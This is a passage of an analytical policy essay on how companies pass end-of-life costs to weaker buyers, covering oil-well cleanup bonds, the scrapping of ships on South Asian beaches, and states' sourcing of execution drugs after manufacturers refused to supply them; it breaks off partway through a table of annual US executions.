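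This differs from the American factories, where Duchin and colleagues found that buyers were less likely than sellers to default. One likely reason is timing. A factory's owner has to meet pollution limits every year, while the plant is earning income that can cover the cost and that a fine or closure would reduce. The main environmental cost of a well comes at the end, when the operator has no income from it left to lose. Healthy companies also want to buy a chemical works with years of profit ahead, whereas a well that will cost more to clean up than it will earn is worth most to a company that won't pay for the cleanup.

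Regulators have trouble acting against such a company once it owns the well. States can order an operator to plug a well that has been idle for too long, fine it, or withdraw its licence to run its other wells. According to Armitage, there are many accounts of weak enforcement, and officials worry that a company under too much pressure will declare bankruptcy and leave the state with all its wells.

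### Shell's exit from onshore Nigeria

Concern about whether the buyer could handle what it was taking on also delayed one of the largest recent exits from an oil region. In January 2024, Shell agreed to sell its onshore subsidiary, the Shell Petroleum Development Company of Nigeria (SPDC), to Renaissance, a consortium of four Nigerian exploration and production companies and the international energy group Petrolin (Shell, 2024). The price was $1.3 billion, plus up to $1.1 billion, mainly for money already owed to the business and cash it held, according to World Oil's *Shell sells Nigerian onshore oil business for $2.4 billion* (2024). Business Recorder describes the business as plagued by spills and theft for years.

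*Renaissance completes acquisition of Shell's Nigerian assets* (The Energy Year, 2025) reports that Nigeria's petroleum regulator, NUPRC, at first blocked the sale because it doubted that Renaissance could take on so large a portfolio. The government approved the sale on 18 December 2024. Sources told S&P Global (2024) that the approval came from President Bola Tinubu, who is officially the oil minister, rather than from the minister of state for oil. The sale closed on 13 March 2025, and the company is now called Renaissance Africa Energy Company.

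Shell held 30% of a joint venture in which the state oil company holds 55%, TotalEnergies' Nigerian subsidiary 10% and Eni's 5%. SPDC ran the fields for all the partners, and the renamed company still does. Shell said at the outset that the deal would preserve SPDC's full operating capabilities. If so, day-to-day operations may change less than they would after a sale to a newcomer. The larger change is financial, because the operator no longer belongs to one of the world's richest oil companies.

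Shell sold the company itself, and a company sold this way normally keeps its debts and legal duties. The duty to clean up past leaks would therefore stay with the business, unless the contract or a court assigns it to someone else. Shell's completion statement does not mention old spills or the eventual cost of closing wells and pipelines. The buyers also borrowed to pay for the deal. Lenders often have first claim on a company's assets if it fails, which would leave less for cleanup.

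The buyers chose to pay more than a billion dollars for the business, but that is weak evidence that they expected to meet these costs. In the single-well example, a buyer that will never pay for plugging might offer as much as $50,000 for a well that is worth −$50,000 to an owner that will. Renaissance has large reserves to lose and may well pay in full. If it could not, the Nigerian state, as the majority partner, and people living near the spills would probably each bear part of the shortfall. A first year or two without problems would be little evidence that the new owner can pay, because the test will come when large bills fall due.

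### Bonds at the point of sale

California has tried to stop companies from passing on cleanup bills. Since 1 January 2024, its Orphan Well Prevention Act (AB 1167) has required financial assurance for the full cost of cleanup when a low-producing well changes hands.

Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, and the consultancy Redwater Insights evaluated the law using state records of transfers from 2019 to 2024. Before the law, 60% of the wells that changed hands were not producing at the end of the year they were transferred, and on average they went to companies less than half the seller's size. In more than half of the deals that involved at least 20 wells, the buyer more than doubled the number it owned. Some buyers had never run a well in California before. After the law took effect, transfers nearly stopped.

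Carbon Tracker counts this as a success, and the fall is what one would expect if many earlier sales had depended on avoiding cleanup costs. But the data cover only one year under the law, and some companies may have hurried to sell before it took effect. A near-total halt could also mean that the law stopped useful sales. Armitage says that small firms often pay more for capital, and so for bonds. Nobody yet knows whether this is mainly because they are more likely to go bankrupt or because lenders and sureties can't tell sound small firms from weak ones. In the first case, the higher price correctly reflects their risk; in the second, a bond requirement will also block sound buyers.

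Stopping a sale also doesn't plug the well, because the old owner can leave it idle. Muehlenbachs (2012), in *A Dynamic Model of Cleanup*, points out that owners who never intend to restart a well still have a reason to call its closure "temporary", because this postpones the cleanup. California's wells are probably safer with a company that could pay for cleanup than with one that couldn't, but success should be measured by how many wells get plugged, and Carbon Tracker's headline result is about transfers.

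The law also has a gap, because California's regulator takes it to cover sales of wells but not sales of the companies that own them. California Resources Corporation acquired the oil company Aera through a company sale of this kind. As long as the regulator keeps to this reading, a seller could avoid the bond by putting its worst wells into a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary.

### Liability that returns to former owners

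A government can make the seller pay for cleanup if the buyer fails, instead of asking the buyer for a bond. Shavell argues that extending liability to a related party reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and some control over what the weaker firm does. A company selling a well has assets at stake, and it has some control because it can choose the buyer, inspect its accounts and insist on a deposit.

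In the example, the seller would still face the $100,000 bill if the buyer did not pay it, so the seller would accept no less than $50,000 for the well, and the buyer would pay no more than that. The joint gain disappears, as it does with a full bond, but neither company has to set money aside at once. If the seller trusts the buyer to pay, the sale can go ahead cheaply. The seller is likely to know more about the well and the buyer than a state official does.

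This remedy works only if the former owner still exists and can pay when the well needs plugging, and if the state pursues that owner. Wells change hands every 13 years on average, so an old well may have had several owners, some of which may have gone out of business. California already had rules that required former operators to plug wells orphaned by their successors, and Carbon Tracker urges the state to enforce them. Yet before 2024, companies sold large numbers of idle wells to much smaller ones. The sellers evidently did not think they were likely enough to be charged for the cleanup to stop selling.

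### The federal proposal to lower bonds

A third approach is to require companies to provide enough money for cleanup before drilling starts, so that it is still available if the well is later sold. The United States government moved towards this in 2024 for wells on federal land by raising the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000, and the minimum for all of an operator's leases in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. The old minimums dated from 1960 and 1951, respectively.

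On 24 June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (2026), which leases federal land for drilling, proposed going back to the old minimum bond amounts. It took comments until 24 August and appears not to have issued a final rule by early October. The higher minimums have had little time to work. They have applied to new leases since June 2024, but operators originally had until June 2026 to raise existing statewide bonds, and the bureau has moved to extend that deadline by a year.

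The bureau's case largely follows companies' objections to the 2024 rule. It argues that bonds tie up money that could go into production. It says small operators may have to offer large amounts of collateral and pay high premiums, and some may be unable to get a bond at all. The bureau also argues that it doesn't need high minimums, because it can raise the bond of any operator that looks risky. Its current policy is to review every bond at least once every five years, and to require full cover from operators with more than half their wells idle. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to operate responsibly and restore well sites.

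Past practice is a reason to doubt that reviews will be enough. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, opposes the change. Its briefing *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026) cites a 2019 federal audit that found 82% of bonds were at the minimum, although the bureau already had the power to ask for more. In 2023 the bureau held an average of $3,873 in bonds per well and estimated the average cleanup cost at $71,000. The bureau tightened its reviews in 2024, so they may work better now, but it would be relying on them to make up most of the difference.

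Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the proposal would leave the public exposed to $6.2 billion in cleanup costs. This is the cost of cleaning up all 91,935 producing wells on federal land, minus the bonds. Taxpayers would owe that much only if every operator failed. The actual cost would be much lower, since many operators will pay for their own wells.

The same briefing also shows a weakness in the 2024 rule. Because the minimum bond is a fixed sum per state, it protects the public least against companies that could leave behind hundreds of wells. The median cost of cleaning up the wells under a statewide bond is about $497,000, which the $500,000 minimum just covers. The average is nearly $4.7 million, because some operators have far more wells than others. At $71,000 a well, that average corresponds to 66 wells, and a $500,000 bond spread over them provides less than $8,000 each.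 With that bond, escaping the bill for the well in the example would still bring a gain of more than $92,000.

The concern about small operators has some basis in theory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of activities they ought to be able to carry on. The objection is strongest for accidents. A small chemical firm may be able to pay the expected cost of a rare disaster but have far too little to pay for the disaster itself. Plugging is different because the cost is nearly certain. If a new well won't earn enough to cover its plugging, it is probably not worth drilling.

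An operator may still be unable to pay the whole sum upfront. One solution, which Carbon Tracker recommends for California, is a sinking fund that the operator pays into while the well is producing. The fund holds the full sum by the time production ends, and a buyer can take it over along with the well.

Some states are raising their requirements while the federal government proposes to lower its own. On 28 September 2026, New Mexico's State Land Office raised its minimum bond for companies that lease its land to $150,000, from between $10,000 and $25,000. KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports that industry groups dispute the office's authority to do this, and that the office has asked a court to confirm it.

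None of these measures is very effective for a well near the end of its producing life. A sinking fund has too little income to draw on, and requiring a full bond may push a financially weak owner into the bankruptcy it was meant to guard against. The remaining sources of money are former owners that can still pay, a levy on the wider industry, and taxpayers.

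## Old ships sold through intermediaries to South Asian beaches

An oil well costs its owner money at the end of its life, but an old ship still earns some, because scrapping yards pay for the steel. The highest bids usually come from yards on three stretches of coast: Chattogram in Bangladesh, Alang in India and Gadani in Pakistan. These yards run ships onto a tidal beach and cut them up there, a practice called beaching. Oil and other toxic waste can escape into the sea, and the work kills people every year. Shipowners seldom deal with the yards directly. Most sell to a cash buyer, an intermediary that buys the ship outright and resells it to a yard.

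### One tanker's last voyage

In 2017 a company in a Greek shipping group sold the crude oil tanker *Maran Centaurus* for more than $16 million to Hsejar Maritime, a cash buyer. A cash buyer pays the owner at once, then has to find a yard, organise the last voyage and bear the risk that scrap prices fall in the meantime.

The tanker got a new name, *Ekta*, and a new flag. A ship's flag is the country that registers it and whose rules it must follow. A new owner can change the flag within days. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) names Comoros, Palau and St Kitts and Nevis as common choices for a last voyage, because their registers do little to oversee ships.

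The *Ekta* then sailed to Chattogram. To beach a ship, a crew drives it at the shore on a high tide, and the falling tide strands it on the mud. Workers with gas torches cut large sections from the hull, and winches drag the pieces up the beach, where other workers cut them into plates. As the hull gets lighter, the winches pull it further ashore. On 30 March 2018, Khalil Mollah fell to his death while working on the *Ekta*. His widow, Hamida Begum, later sued a British company over the sale.

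### What the owner gains

Yards price a ship by its light displacement tonnage (LDT), the weight of the ship itself without cargo or fuel. The prices below come from GMS's *Global Ship Recycling Market Insights*, published on 8 September 2026. They are for ships carrying dry bulk cargo such as grain or ore, except the Turkish range, which covers all ship types.

| Destination | Price per tonne | Price of a 10,000-tonne ship | Gain compared with Turkey |
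|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | $500 | $5.00 million | $2.16–2.38 million |
| Bangladesh | $475 | $4.75 million | $1.91–2.13 million |
| India | $465 | $4.65 million | $1.81–2.03 million |
| Turkey | $262–284 | $2.62–2.84 million | – |

Yards in the EU usually pay less than Turkish ones, so the gain over an EU yard is generally larger still.

GMS is itself a cash buyer, and it knew of no new sales that week, so its figures are estimates of what yards would pay. Prices also change quickly. Blueconomy's *Demolizione navi in Asia meridionale* later gave prices for bulk carriers of about $485 a tonne in Bangladesh, $430 in India and $300 in Turkey. At those prices, the gain over selling in Turkey would fall to $1.85 million in Bangladesh and $1.3 million in India. The original owner doesn't receive the whole gain, because the cash buyer takes a margin and pays for the voyage.

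Low standards explain only part of the price gap. According to MarineLink's *GMS Calls on EU to Include Indian Recycling Yards on List*, GMS calculates that Alang's yards send 75% of hull steel to mills that roll it into new plate and beams without melting it, while most European yards melt nearly all of theirs. Steel that needs less processing is worth more to a yard, and wages in South Asia are lower. A careful yard at Alang could probably still outbid a Turkish one, though by less than a careless yard could.

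### The 2025 figures and what the industry disputes

The most widely quoted figures on shipbreaking come from NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a coalition that campaigns against beaching. It counted 321 ships scrapped worldwide in 2025. South Asia received 214 of them, which is two thirds of the ships but 85% of the tonnage, because the largest ships tend to go there. Of the rest, 49 went to Turkey, 14 to the EU and 44 elsewhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *NGO Shipbreaking Platform Reports on 2025 and Calls for More Regulation* (2026). Eleven workers died in the South Asian yards and at least 62 were injured. The coalition compiles its data from several sources, cross-checks them where it can and takes no responsibility for their accuracy.

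Shipowners mainly dispute what the figures imply about today's yards, rather than the counts. In *What's happening in ship recycling?* (2026), BIMCO, an international shipping association, accepts that yards in the region have harmed the environment and injured or killed workers. But it argues that Alang began to improve in 2012 and that changes are now visible across South Asia. More than 110 Indian yards hold private certificates of compliance with the Hong Kong Convention, the international treaty on ship recycling.

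The death count is also weak evidence that beaches are more dangerous than Turkish yards. NGO Shipbreaking Platform reports three fatal accidents within a few months at Aliağa, the Turkish shipbreaking centre, one of them at an EU-approved yard. Turkey scrapped less than 700,000 gross tons in 2025, while South Asia scrapped more than 6 million, so three deaths in a year in Turkey would be a higher rate per ton than eleven in South Asia. With numbers this small, one bad month could reverse the comparison, and South Asian yards may report fewer of their accidents. Neither count includes people who die years later from asbestos. The evidence that beaching pollutes more is stronger, since oil that spills on a tidal flat is hard to contain.

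### Why rules tied to a ship's flag fail

Three sets of rules are supposed to govern where a ship can be scrapped, but an owner can avoid much of their effect by changing the ship's flag or the stated purpose of its voyage.

Since 31 December 2018, the EU Ship Recycling Regulation has required large seagoing ships that fly the flag of an EU country to be scrapped at a yard on the European Commission's European List. The list has 41 yards, of which 30 are in the EU, Norway and the UK, 10 in Turkey and one in the United States. The requirement no longer applies if the owner switches the ship to a non-EU flag before scrapping. The gas carrier *Seapeak Asia* left the Spanish register for the Bahamas in September 2025 and moved to St Kitts and Nevis in December. NGO Shipbreaking Platform believes the flag changes were meant to evade the Regulation. The ship went to a beach in Chattogram where,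 according to local sources, it struck and killed two workers as it came ashore at night.

Only 5% of EU ships' tonnage was recycled within the EU between 2019 and 2025, according to a study by NGO Shipbreaking Platform and the campaign group Transport & Environment, cited in PortNews' *European Parliament votes to keep two Indian shipbreaking yards off EU list*. Some of the other 95% went to approved yards in Turkey, so that share overstates evasion.

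The Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on hazardous waste, applies whatever flag a ship flies. A country may export such waste only with the importing country's consent, and an amendment bans exports from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to non-members such as India and Bangladesh. EU law implements the ban. But a ship becomes waste only when its owner intends to get rid of it, so an owner can send it out of Europe as a working vessel and wait until it has left to announce the decision to scrap it. The Maritime Executive's *NGO Says EU Approval of Indian Scrappers Would Set a Double Standard* describes cash buyers who take ships from the EU to neutral countries, where they claim to have a buyer or to be looking for one. Critics say the ships only stop there on the way to the Asian yards.

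The Hong Kong Convention has been in force since 26 June 2025. It requires an inventory of each ship's hazardous materials and a recycling plan, and it binds the countries where the yards are as well as flag states. India and Bangladesh therefore keep their treaty duties over their yards even when a ship changes flag. However, the treaty permits beaching and leaves those governments to authorise their own yards. The yard where *Seapeak Asia* reportedly killed two people had such an authorisation.

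A rule would be harder to avoid if it applied to ships that use European ports, whatever their flag. Consultants to the European Commission proposed such a scheme in 2016, but the EU has not adopted it. Every ship that called at an EU port would have bought a licence, and part of the money would have gone into a fund for that ship. Its last owner could have collected the fund by scrapping the ship at an approved yard, which would have offset some of the price gap. The fund resembles the sinking fund for oil wells.

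### The proposal to approve two Indian yards

On 22 July 2026 the European Commission proposed adding two yards at Alang to the European List. They would be the first South Asian yards on the list. One belongs to the Shree Ram group and the other to YSI Recyclers. After inspections, the Commission concluded that both met the Regulation's requirements. gCaptain reports that both use beaching.

NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *European Commission Must Not Approve Beaching Yards on the Updated EU List* concedes that the Regulation doesn't explicitly prohibit beaching. But the Regulation requires yards to handle hazardous materials and waste only on impermeable floors with effective drainage, and the dispute is over whether Alang yards meet this requirement. GMS says that modern Alang yards have such floors. The campaigners reply that the concrete lies under the area where workers cut up sections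 already removed from the ship, while the hull stands on mud. They point to a heavy fuel spill in June 2026 at Priya Blue, another Alang yard, that was visible 10 kilometres away.

The European Parliament's environment committee objected to the proposal on 4 November by 48 votes to 26, and the full Parliament did so on 25 November by 377 to 214, with 24 abstentions. The vote is not binding, so the Commission can maintain, amend or withdraw its proposal. The EU's member states still have to vote on the new list. Hindustan Times' *India should answer European Parliament's objection on Alang with verifiable standards* described the final decision as still open in early December.

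Commercial interests influenced both sides. Shipowners want more capacity and better prices, and warn that thousands of ships will need scrapping over the next decade. European recyclers and steelmakers want the scrap. According to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER warns Indian ship recycling yard approvals could undermine EU scrap supply*, European yards operated below 30% of capacity in 2025. There may still be a shortage of capacity for large ships, because many of those yards are too small for them.

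The two Indian yards would add little capacity. Together they could scrap about 132,000 tonnes a year, or thirteen ships of 10,000 tonnes, roughly 3% of Alang's capacity. Approving them would matter more as a precedent, since 35 Indian yards have applied. It would also weaken the incentive to change flags. The owner of a 10,000-tonne bulk carrier gains around $2 million by switching flag and selling to Bangladesh instead of Turkey. If approved Indian yards paid the usual Alang price, the gain over selling to them would be only $100,000 at GMS's prices, or $550,000 at Blueconomy's. The gain would probably be larger than that, because better floors and waste treatment cost money and approved yards would likely pay somewhat less.

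A longer list of approved yards would reduce harm only if the yards on it are cleaner than the ones owners use now. If inspectors approve yards that are no better, owners who now send ships to Turkey could legally sell them for scrapping on a beach.

### Whether the seller stays answerable

Some shipowners sell old ships to a cash buyer, a company that resells them to breaking yards on the beach, but courts in three countries have not accepted that sale as a shield from responsibility. Like rules that return liability for oil wells to their former owners, this approach puts the cost on the party that had the money and chose the buyer.

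In March 2018 the Rotterdam District Court convicted the Dutch shipping company Seatrade of breaking the EU's rules on waste shipments. In 2012 Seatrade had sent four refrigerated cargo ships from Rotterdam and Hamburg for scrapping, one to India, one to Bangladesh and two to Turkey. All four were still seaworthy, and the company argued that working ships could not be waste. The court held that they had become waste before they left port, because Seatrade had already decided to scrap them. It imposed fines of up to €750,000 and banned two executives from working for a shipping company for a year. It rejected the prosecutor's request for prison sentences, partly because this was the first criminal prosecution of its kind.

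At 2026 prices, a €750,000 fine is less than the extra money from one 10,000-tonne ship. The ban on executives was probably the greater deterrent. Norway went further in the case of the *Harrier*, a cargo ship that had lain idle there for years. The ship broke down off the Norwegian coast in February 2017, soon after its sale to a company linked to the cash buyer Wirana. The stated plan was to repair it in Dubai and put it back to work, but investigators concluded that it was bound for the beach at Gadani. Wirana accepted a fine of 7 million kroner. In 2020 a Norwegian court sentenced the former owner, Georg Eide, to six months in prison for assisting an attempted illegal export, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The court found that selling to an intermediary did not clear him, because he had known at the time that the ship was going for scrap.

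Both convictions depended on proof of what the seller intended while the ship was still in European waters. Much of that proof came from Seatrade's own correspondence, and the *Harrier* might have reached Pakistan if its engine hadn't failed. This suggests that many owners who put less in writing escape prosecution.

Maran (UK) Ltd, a London company, had helped to arrange the sale of the *Maran Centaurus*. Hamida Begum's claim against the company raised the different question of whether a seller owes a duty of care to workers at a yard it has no contract with. English law does not usually hold one party liable for harm that another inflicts. Maran argued that the yard's working methods had caused Mollah's death and that Maran had no control over them. It asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial.

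In March 2021 the Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Coulson, who gave the main judgment, considered two routes to liability. The first was ordinary negligence. Maran could arguably tell from the price and the small amount of fuel on board that the tanker was going to Bangladesh, where the danger to workers was well known, and it could have insisted on a sale to a safer yard. The second was an exception for a party that creates a danger which somebody else then sets off. Maran had arguably created such a danger by sending the ship to a place where workers would have to dismantle it in dangerous conditions. The sale contract required the buyer to choose a yard with good safety practices, but Coulson thought both parties knew the buyer would ignore this.

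The court decided only that the claim had a realistic chance of success, not that Maran was liable. It left open whether Begum had sued too late under Bangladeshi law, which allows one year. But its reasoning weakens the protection a seller gets from using an intermediary. A seller can't safely rely on a contract clause it expects the buyer to ignore if it knows where the ship is going and accepts a price that only a beaching yard would pay.

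### Refusing the beaches or paying to improve them

Some companies avoid this risk by refusing to sell to beaching yards. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers has advised its members to avoid both beaching and cash buyers, and the NGO Shipbreaking Platform says Petrobras, SBM and Shell already do.

Refusal works better here than it would in many markets, because each ship is scrapped only once. If its owner pays for a clean yard, no competitor can beach the same ship. Beaching yards might offer more to attract another, but that would mostly hasten the scrapping of a ship that would have been beached anyway. Refusal fails when the owner sells the ship before the end of its life to a company with no such policy. This could happen to many ships. PortNews' *Global ship recycling drops 13%* cites Clarksons Research data showing that nearly a fifth of the world fleet by tonnage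 is at least 20 years old, as strong earnings keep old ships in service.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had been sending its old ships mainly to yards in China and Turkey, but in February 2016 it said it would also use selected yards at Alang. It expected to retire more ships and estimated that keeping to its existing options would cost about $150 million more over five years. It also argued that most of the world's ships would go to South Asian beaches whatever Maersk did, so a large customer could do more good by raising standards there. Maersk sent its first two ships, *Maersk Georgia* and *Maersk Wyoming*, to Shree Ram, required the yard to meet Maersk's standards and posted staff there to check.

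Campaigners objected that no improvement could make a tidal beach suitable for dismantling ships, and that Maersk's business would make the method seem respectable. They also accused Maersk of being ready to move ships out of EU registers if the EU would not approve yards at Alang. The policy Maersk defended also saved it money, which is a reason to check the results carefully.

Whether Maersk's approach does more good than refusing to use the beaches depends on how many other ships benefit from the improvements. Suppose that scrapping a ship does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary beach, 0.7 on an improved beach and 0.3 in a clean yard. Refusing the beaches and using the clean yard prevents 0.7 units of harm per ship, while using the improved beach prevents only 0.3. Maersk's approach therefore does more good only if the beach yard also uses the better methods on at least two other ships, and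 would not have done so without Maersk.

The evidence suggests that methods at Alang have improved, but it doesn't show how much Maersk contributed. The Shree Ram facility that the Commission proposed to approve in 2026 belongs to the group that took Maersk's first two ships. But BIMCO dates the improvements from 2012, four years before Maersk returned, and yards also had reason to prepare for the Hong Kong Convention. Certificates and new floors also don't directly measure harm. A convincing test would compare injuries and pollution at the yards Maersk used with those at similar yards it didn't.

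Maersk can also influence only the yards that want its business, and public oversight of the others remains weak. NGO Shipbreaking Platform cites a 2022 audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, which found that the pollution regulator in Gujarat, the state that includes Alang, was chronically understaffed. In 2025 the regulator moved shipbreaking into a less strict pollution category, which doubled the length of permits to ten years and halved the number of inspections.

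## Execution drugs after manufacturers refused to supply them

Between 2011 and 2016, the companies that made the drugs for American lethal injections tried to stop prisons from getting them. A drug company has less control over where its product ends up than a shipowner who pays a clean yard to scrap a ship, because it sells vials to wholesalers by the thousand and an execution takes only a few. Some states stopped executing people, at least for a time, while others found less careful suppliers or other methods of execution.

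Most states had long used three drugs in turn: an anaesthetic, a paralytic that stops breathing, and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. If the anaesthetic failed, the paralytic could keep the prisoner from showing pain (Associated Press, *Pentobarbital, the Drug Used in Tennessee’s Failed Execution, Has Come Under Past Scrutiny*, 2026). The usual anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, was the first to run short.

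### How manufacturers cut off the prisons

Hospira, the only American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, left the market on 21 January 2011. It had planned to make the drug at its plant in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions. Hospira sold through wholesalers and told reporters that it "could not prevent the drug from being diverted" to prisons, according to *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure*. It also feared that Italy would hold it liable, as Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* reported. Hospira had never condoned the drug's use in executions, but it left because of the legal risk. Its exit prolonged a shortage of the drug in hospitals.

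Many states switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors also use to control severe seizures. The Danish company Lundbeck sold it as Nembutal. Lundbeck did not supply prisons directly, but its chief executive said they could buy the drug through stores and wholesalers (Gabbatt and Batty, 2011, *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections*).

In July 2011, after months of protest, Lundbeck moved to control who received the drug by ending sales through ordinary wholesale channels and having a specialty pharmacy ship each order directly to the customer. PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (2011) reports that customers had to sign a form before receiving the drug. Lundbeck also reviewed every order, and hospitals kept their access, according to The Hindu. When Lundbeck sold the drug to the American company Akorn later that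 year, it made the restrictions part of the deal.

The United Kingdom banned exports of pentobarbital and two other execution drugs to the United States in April 2011. In December the EU began requiring official permission to export thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs, to prevent their sale for executions. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira the year before, restricted seven more drugs, including paralytics, potassium chloride and the sedative midazolam. That closed the last open-market source of federally approved drugs used in lethal injections.

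These agreements bind only the customers who sign them. The manufacturer can't use them to recall vials that a prison already holds, and it can enforce them only if it finds out that a customer has broken its promise. They don't stop a pharmacist from making a copy of the drug. Lundbeck said it could not guarantee that prisons would get none of the drug.

### Foreign sellers and compounding pharmacies

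States first looked abroad for the drugs. Arizona bought thiopental from a foreign supplier, and Nebraska found a source in India. In 2011 federal agents seized doses that South Carolina and other states had imported illegally, according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. Texas later ordered thiopental from an Indian supplier with no pharmaceutical experience, and the Food and Drug Administration seized the shipments in 2015. In 2018 an Oklahoma official admitted to dealing with "seedy" people in his search for drugs.

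Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs under lighter federal oversight than manufacturers, were a more lasting source. They normally adapt a medicine to one patient, for instance by leaving out an ingredient that causes an allergy. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in an execution in October 2012. In March 2013, Colorado's prison director wrote to 97 compounding pharmacies in the state to ask for thiopental, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Compounding Pharmacies*. The center, a research organisation, takes no position on the death penalty itself but criticises how states apply it.

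A manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA that its process yields a sterile product of consistent strength that stays stable until its expiry date. The FDA does not approve compounded drugs. A pharmacist may weigh the powder wrongly, start with impure powder or let germs in while mixing, and a small batch may lose strength in storage sooner than expected.

In 2012 a Massachusetts compounding pharmacy caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that infected more than 700 people and killed at least 63. The FDA found microbes in all 50 vials it tested. An infection has no time to develop in a prisoner who dies within minutes, but a weak dose could leave the prisoner conscious or alive, and impurities might make the injection painful.

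### Rite-Away in Texas

In July 2024, Eisner, a reporter at the American broadcaster NPR, identified one of these suppliers as Rite-Away, a compounding pharmacy in San Antonio. It had provided pentobarbital to Texas from early 2019 until at least late 2023. The state executed more than 20 people in that time.

The pharmacist who made the drug described the arrangement to Eisner. A woman working for the state asked him to do it and said she had already approached several other places. Someone from the prison department then brought him the active ingredient as a powder. He mixed it with sterile water, alcohol and the solvent propylene glycol in the pharmacy's sterile room. Most of his colleagues didn't know what the drug was for. Making and testing a batch took a few weeks, and then the state collected the bottles.

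He charged $200 to $300 a bottle and made about ten at a time, so a batch brought in $3,000 at most. Prison staff told him he could charge more. He opposed the death penalty but reasoned that he had not sentenced anybody to die.

Texas inspectors found that Rite-Away had broken more than a dozen rules over a decade, including some on preparing sterile drugs. The pharmacist said these violations did not affect the execution drugs. Federal regulators sued another San Antonio pharmacy with the same owner over its opioid sales. That pharmacy agreed to pay $275,000 and denied liability.

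Greenpark, which supplied Texas before Rite-Away, had a worse record. State inspectors cited it for 48 violations in eight years. They put its licence on probation in 2016, after it gave three children the wrong drug and one of them needed emergency care. The Death Penalty Information Center (2024) adds that Greenpark had forged quality control documents.

This evidence shows that Texas relied on less careful suppliers than Hospira or Lundbeck, but it doesn't prove that the state injected anyone with a weak or contaminated drug. The Texas case also shows why near-universal refusal may not be enough. Other producers must pump a lot more oil to replace a big producer that leaves, but one willing pharmacist with a few dozen bottles can supply a state's executions for years.

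### Secrecy and prices

More than a dozen states have passed "shield" laws that hide details such as who supplies the drugs. Supporters argue that suppliers and medical staff need protection. Missouri's law dates from 2007, before the refusals, which later gave states a stronger reason for secrecy. Secrecy makes it harder for a manufacturer to find out which customer broke its agreement by supplying the drugs, and for a prisoner's lawyers to challenge a drug of unknown origin.

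Secrecy also seems to bring suppliers back. South Carolina carried out no executions for 13 years after 2011, largely because it couldn't get drugs. It passed a shield law in 2023 to keep suppliers' identities secret, and resumed executions with pentobarbital in 2024. Idaho's shield law worked less quickly. A year after passing it, the state was still having so much trouble getting drugs that it authorised the firing squad.

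Idaho paid about $25,000 for the drugs used in its two executions in 2011 and 2012. In October 2023 it paid $50,000 for three doses, and a few months later it paid $100,000 for three more. Tennessee has spent over $1 million since 2023, but WKNO's *Tennessee paid $1M for lethal injection drugs* (2026) notes that nobody outside the government knows how many doses that bought.

Rite-Away's low price suggests that these sums pay for risk and secrecy more than for ingredients. The expense has not deterred states that want to carry out executions. Demand hardly responds to price, so the replacement rate depends mainly on whether a state can find any supplier.

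### Untested combinations, nitrogen and the firing squad

Some states replaced the anaesthetic with midazolam, which doctors normally use to calm patients before a procedure. In 2014 Arizona took nearly two hours to kill Joseph Wood with midazolam and an opioid painkiller. The same year, Oklahoma used midazolam in a three-drug execution of Clayton Lockett, who writhed, tried to speak, and died about 40 minutes after the execution began. State investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line, so midazolam was at most part of the cause.

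In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the use of midazolam and held that prisoners who challenge a method of execution must identify an available alternative. Oklahoma's prisoners had proposed thiopental and pentobarbital, but the state could no longer get either. The manufacturers' refusals therefore made it harder for these prisoners to successfully challenge a worse drug.

In January 2024, Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen. The prisoner breathes the gas through a mask and dies from lack of oxygen. The shortage of drugs was not Alabama's only motive, since it had also failed to find a usable vein in several lethal injections. Anthony Boyd's execution in 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes (Death Penalty Information Center, *DPI Year End Report 2025*, 2025). He had asked for a firing squad, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the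 court had denied him "the barest form of mercy" (Davis Vanguard, *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States*, 2026). In June 2026, a federal appeals court sent back another Alabama prisoner's challenge for more study of whether the method is unconstitutionally cruel (Boone, *What to know about the evolution of execution methods in the US*, 2026).

Louisiana also used nitrogen in 2025, ending a 15-year pause in executions. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes the pause to a lack of drugs. South Carolina executed three prisoners by firing squad that year. The firing squad has been Idaho's main method since July 2026.

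The federal government used pentobarbital in 13 executions in 2020 and 2021, then withdrew the protocol in January 2025 because it was unsure whether the drug was humane. In April 2026 the Justice Department restored the protocol and moved to allow firing squads and electric chairs in some cases. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to add firing squad to federal execution methods* reports that federal death row was nearly empty and that officials would not say whether they had any pentobarbital.

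Lethal injection remains the usual method. Georgia, Tennessee and Texas give a second dose of pentobarbital only if the first fails, while South Carolina automatically gives two doses of 5 grams about ten minutes apart.

### How many executions the refusals prevented

The figures up to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). The figure for 2026 comes from El Cronista's *US reaches 39 executions in 2026 after two carried out Thursday* (2026) and covers the year up to mid- or late November.

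| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
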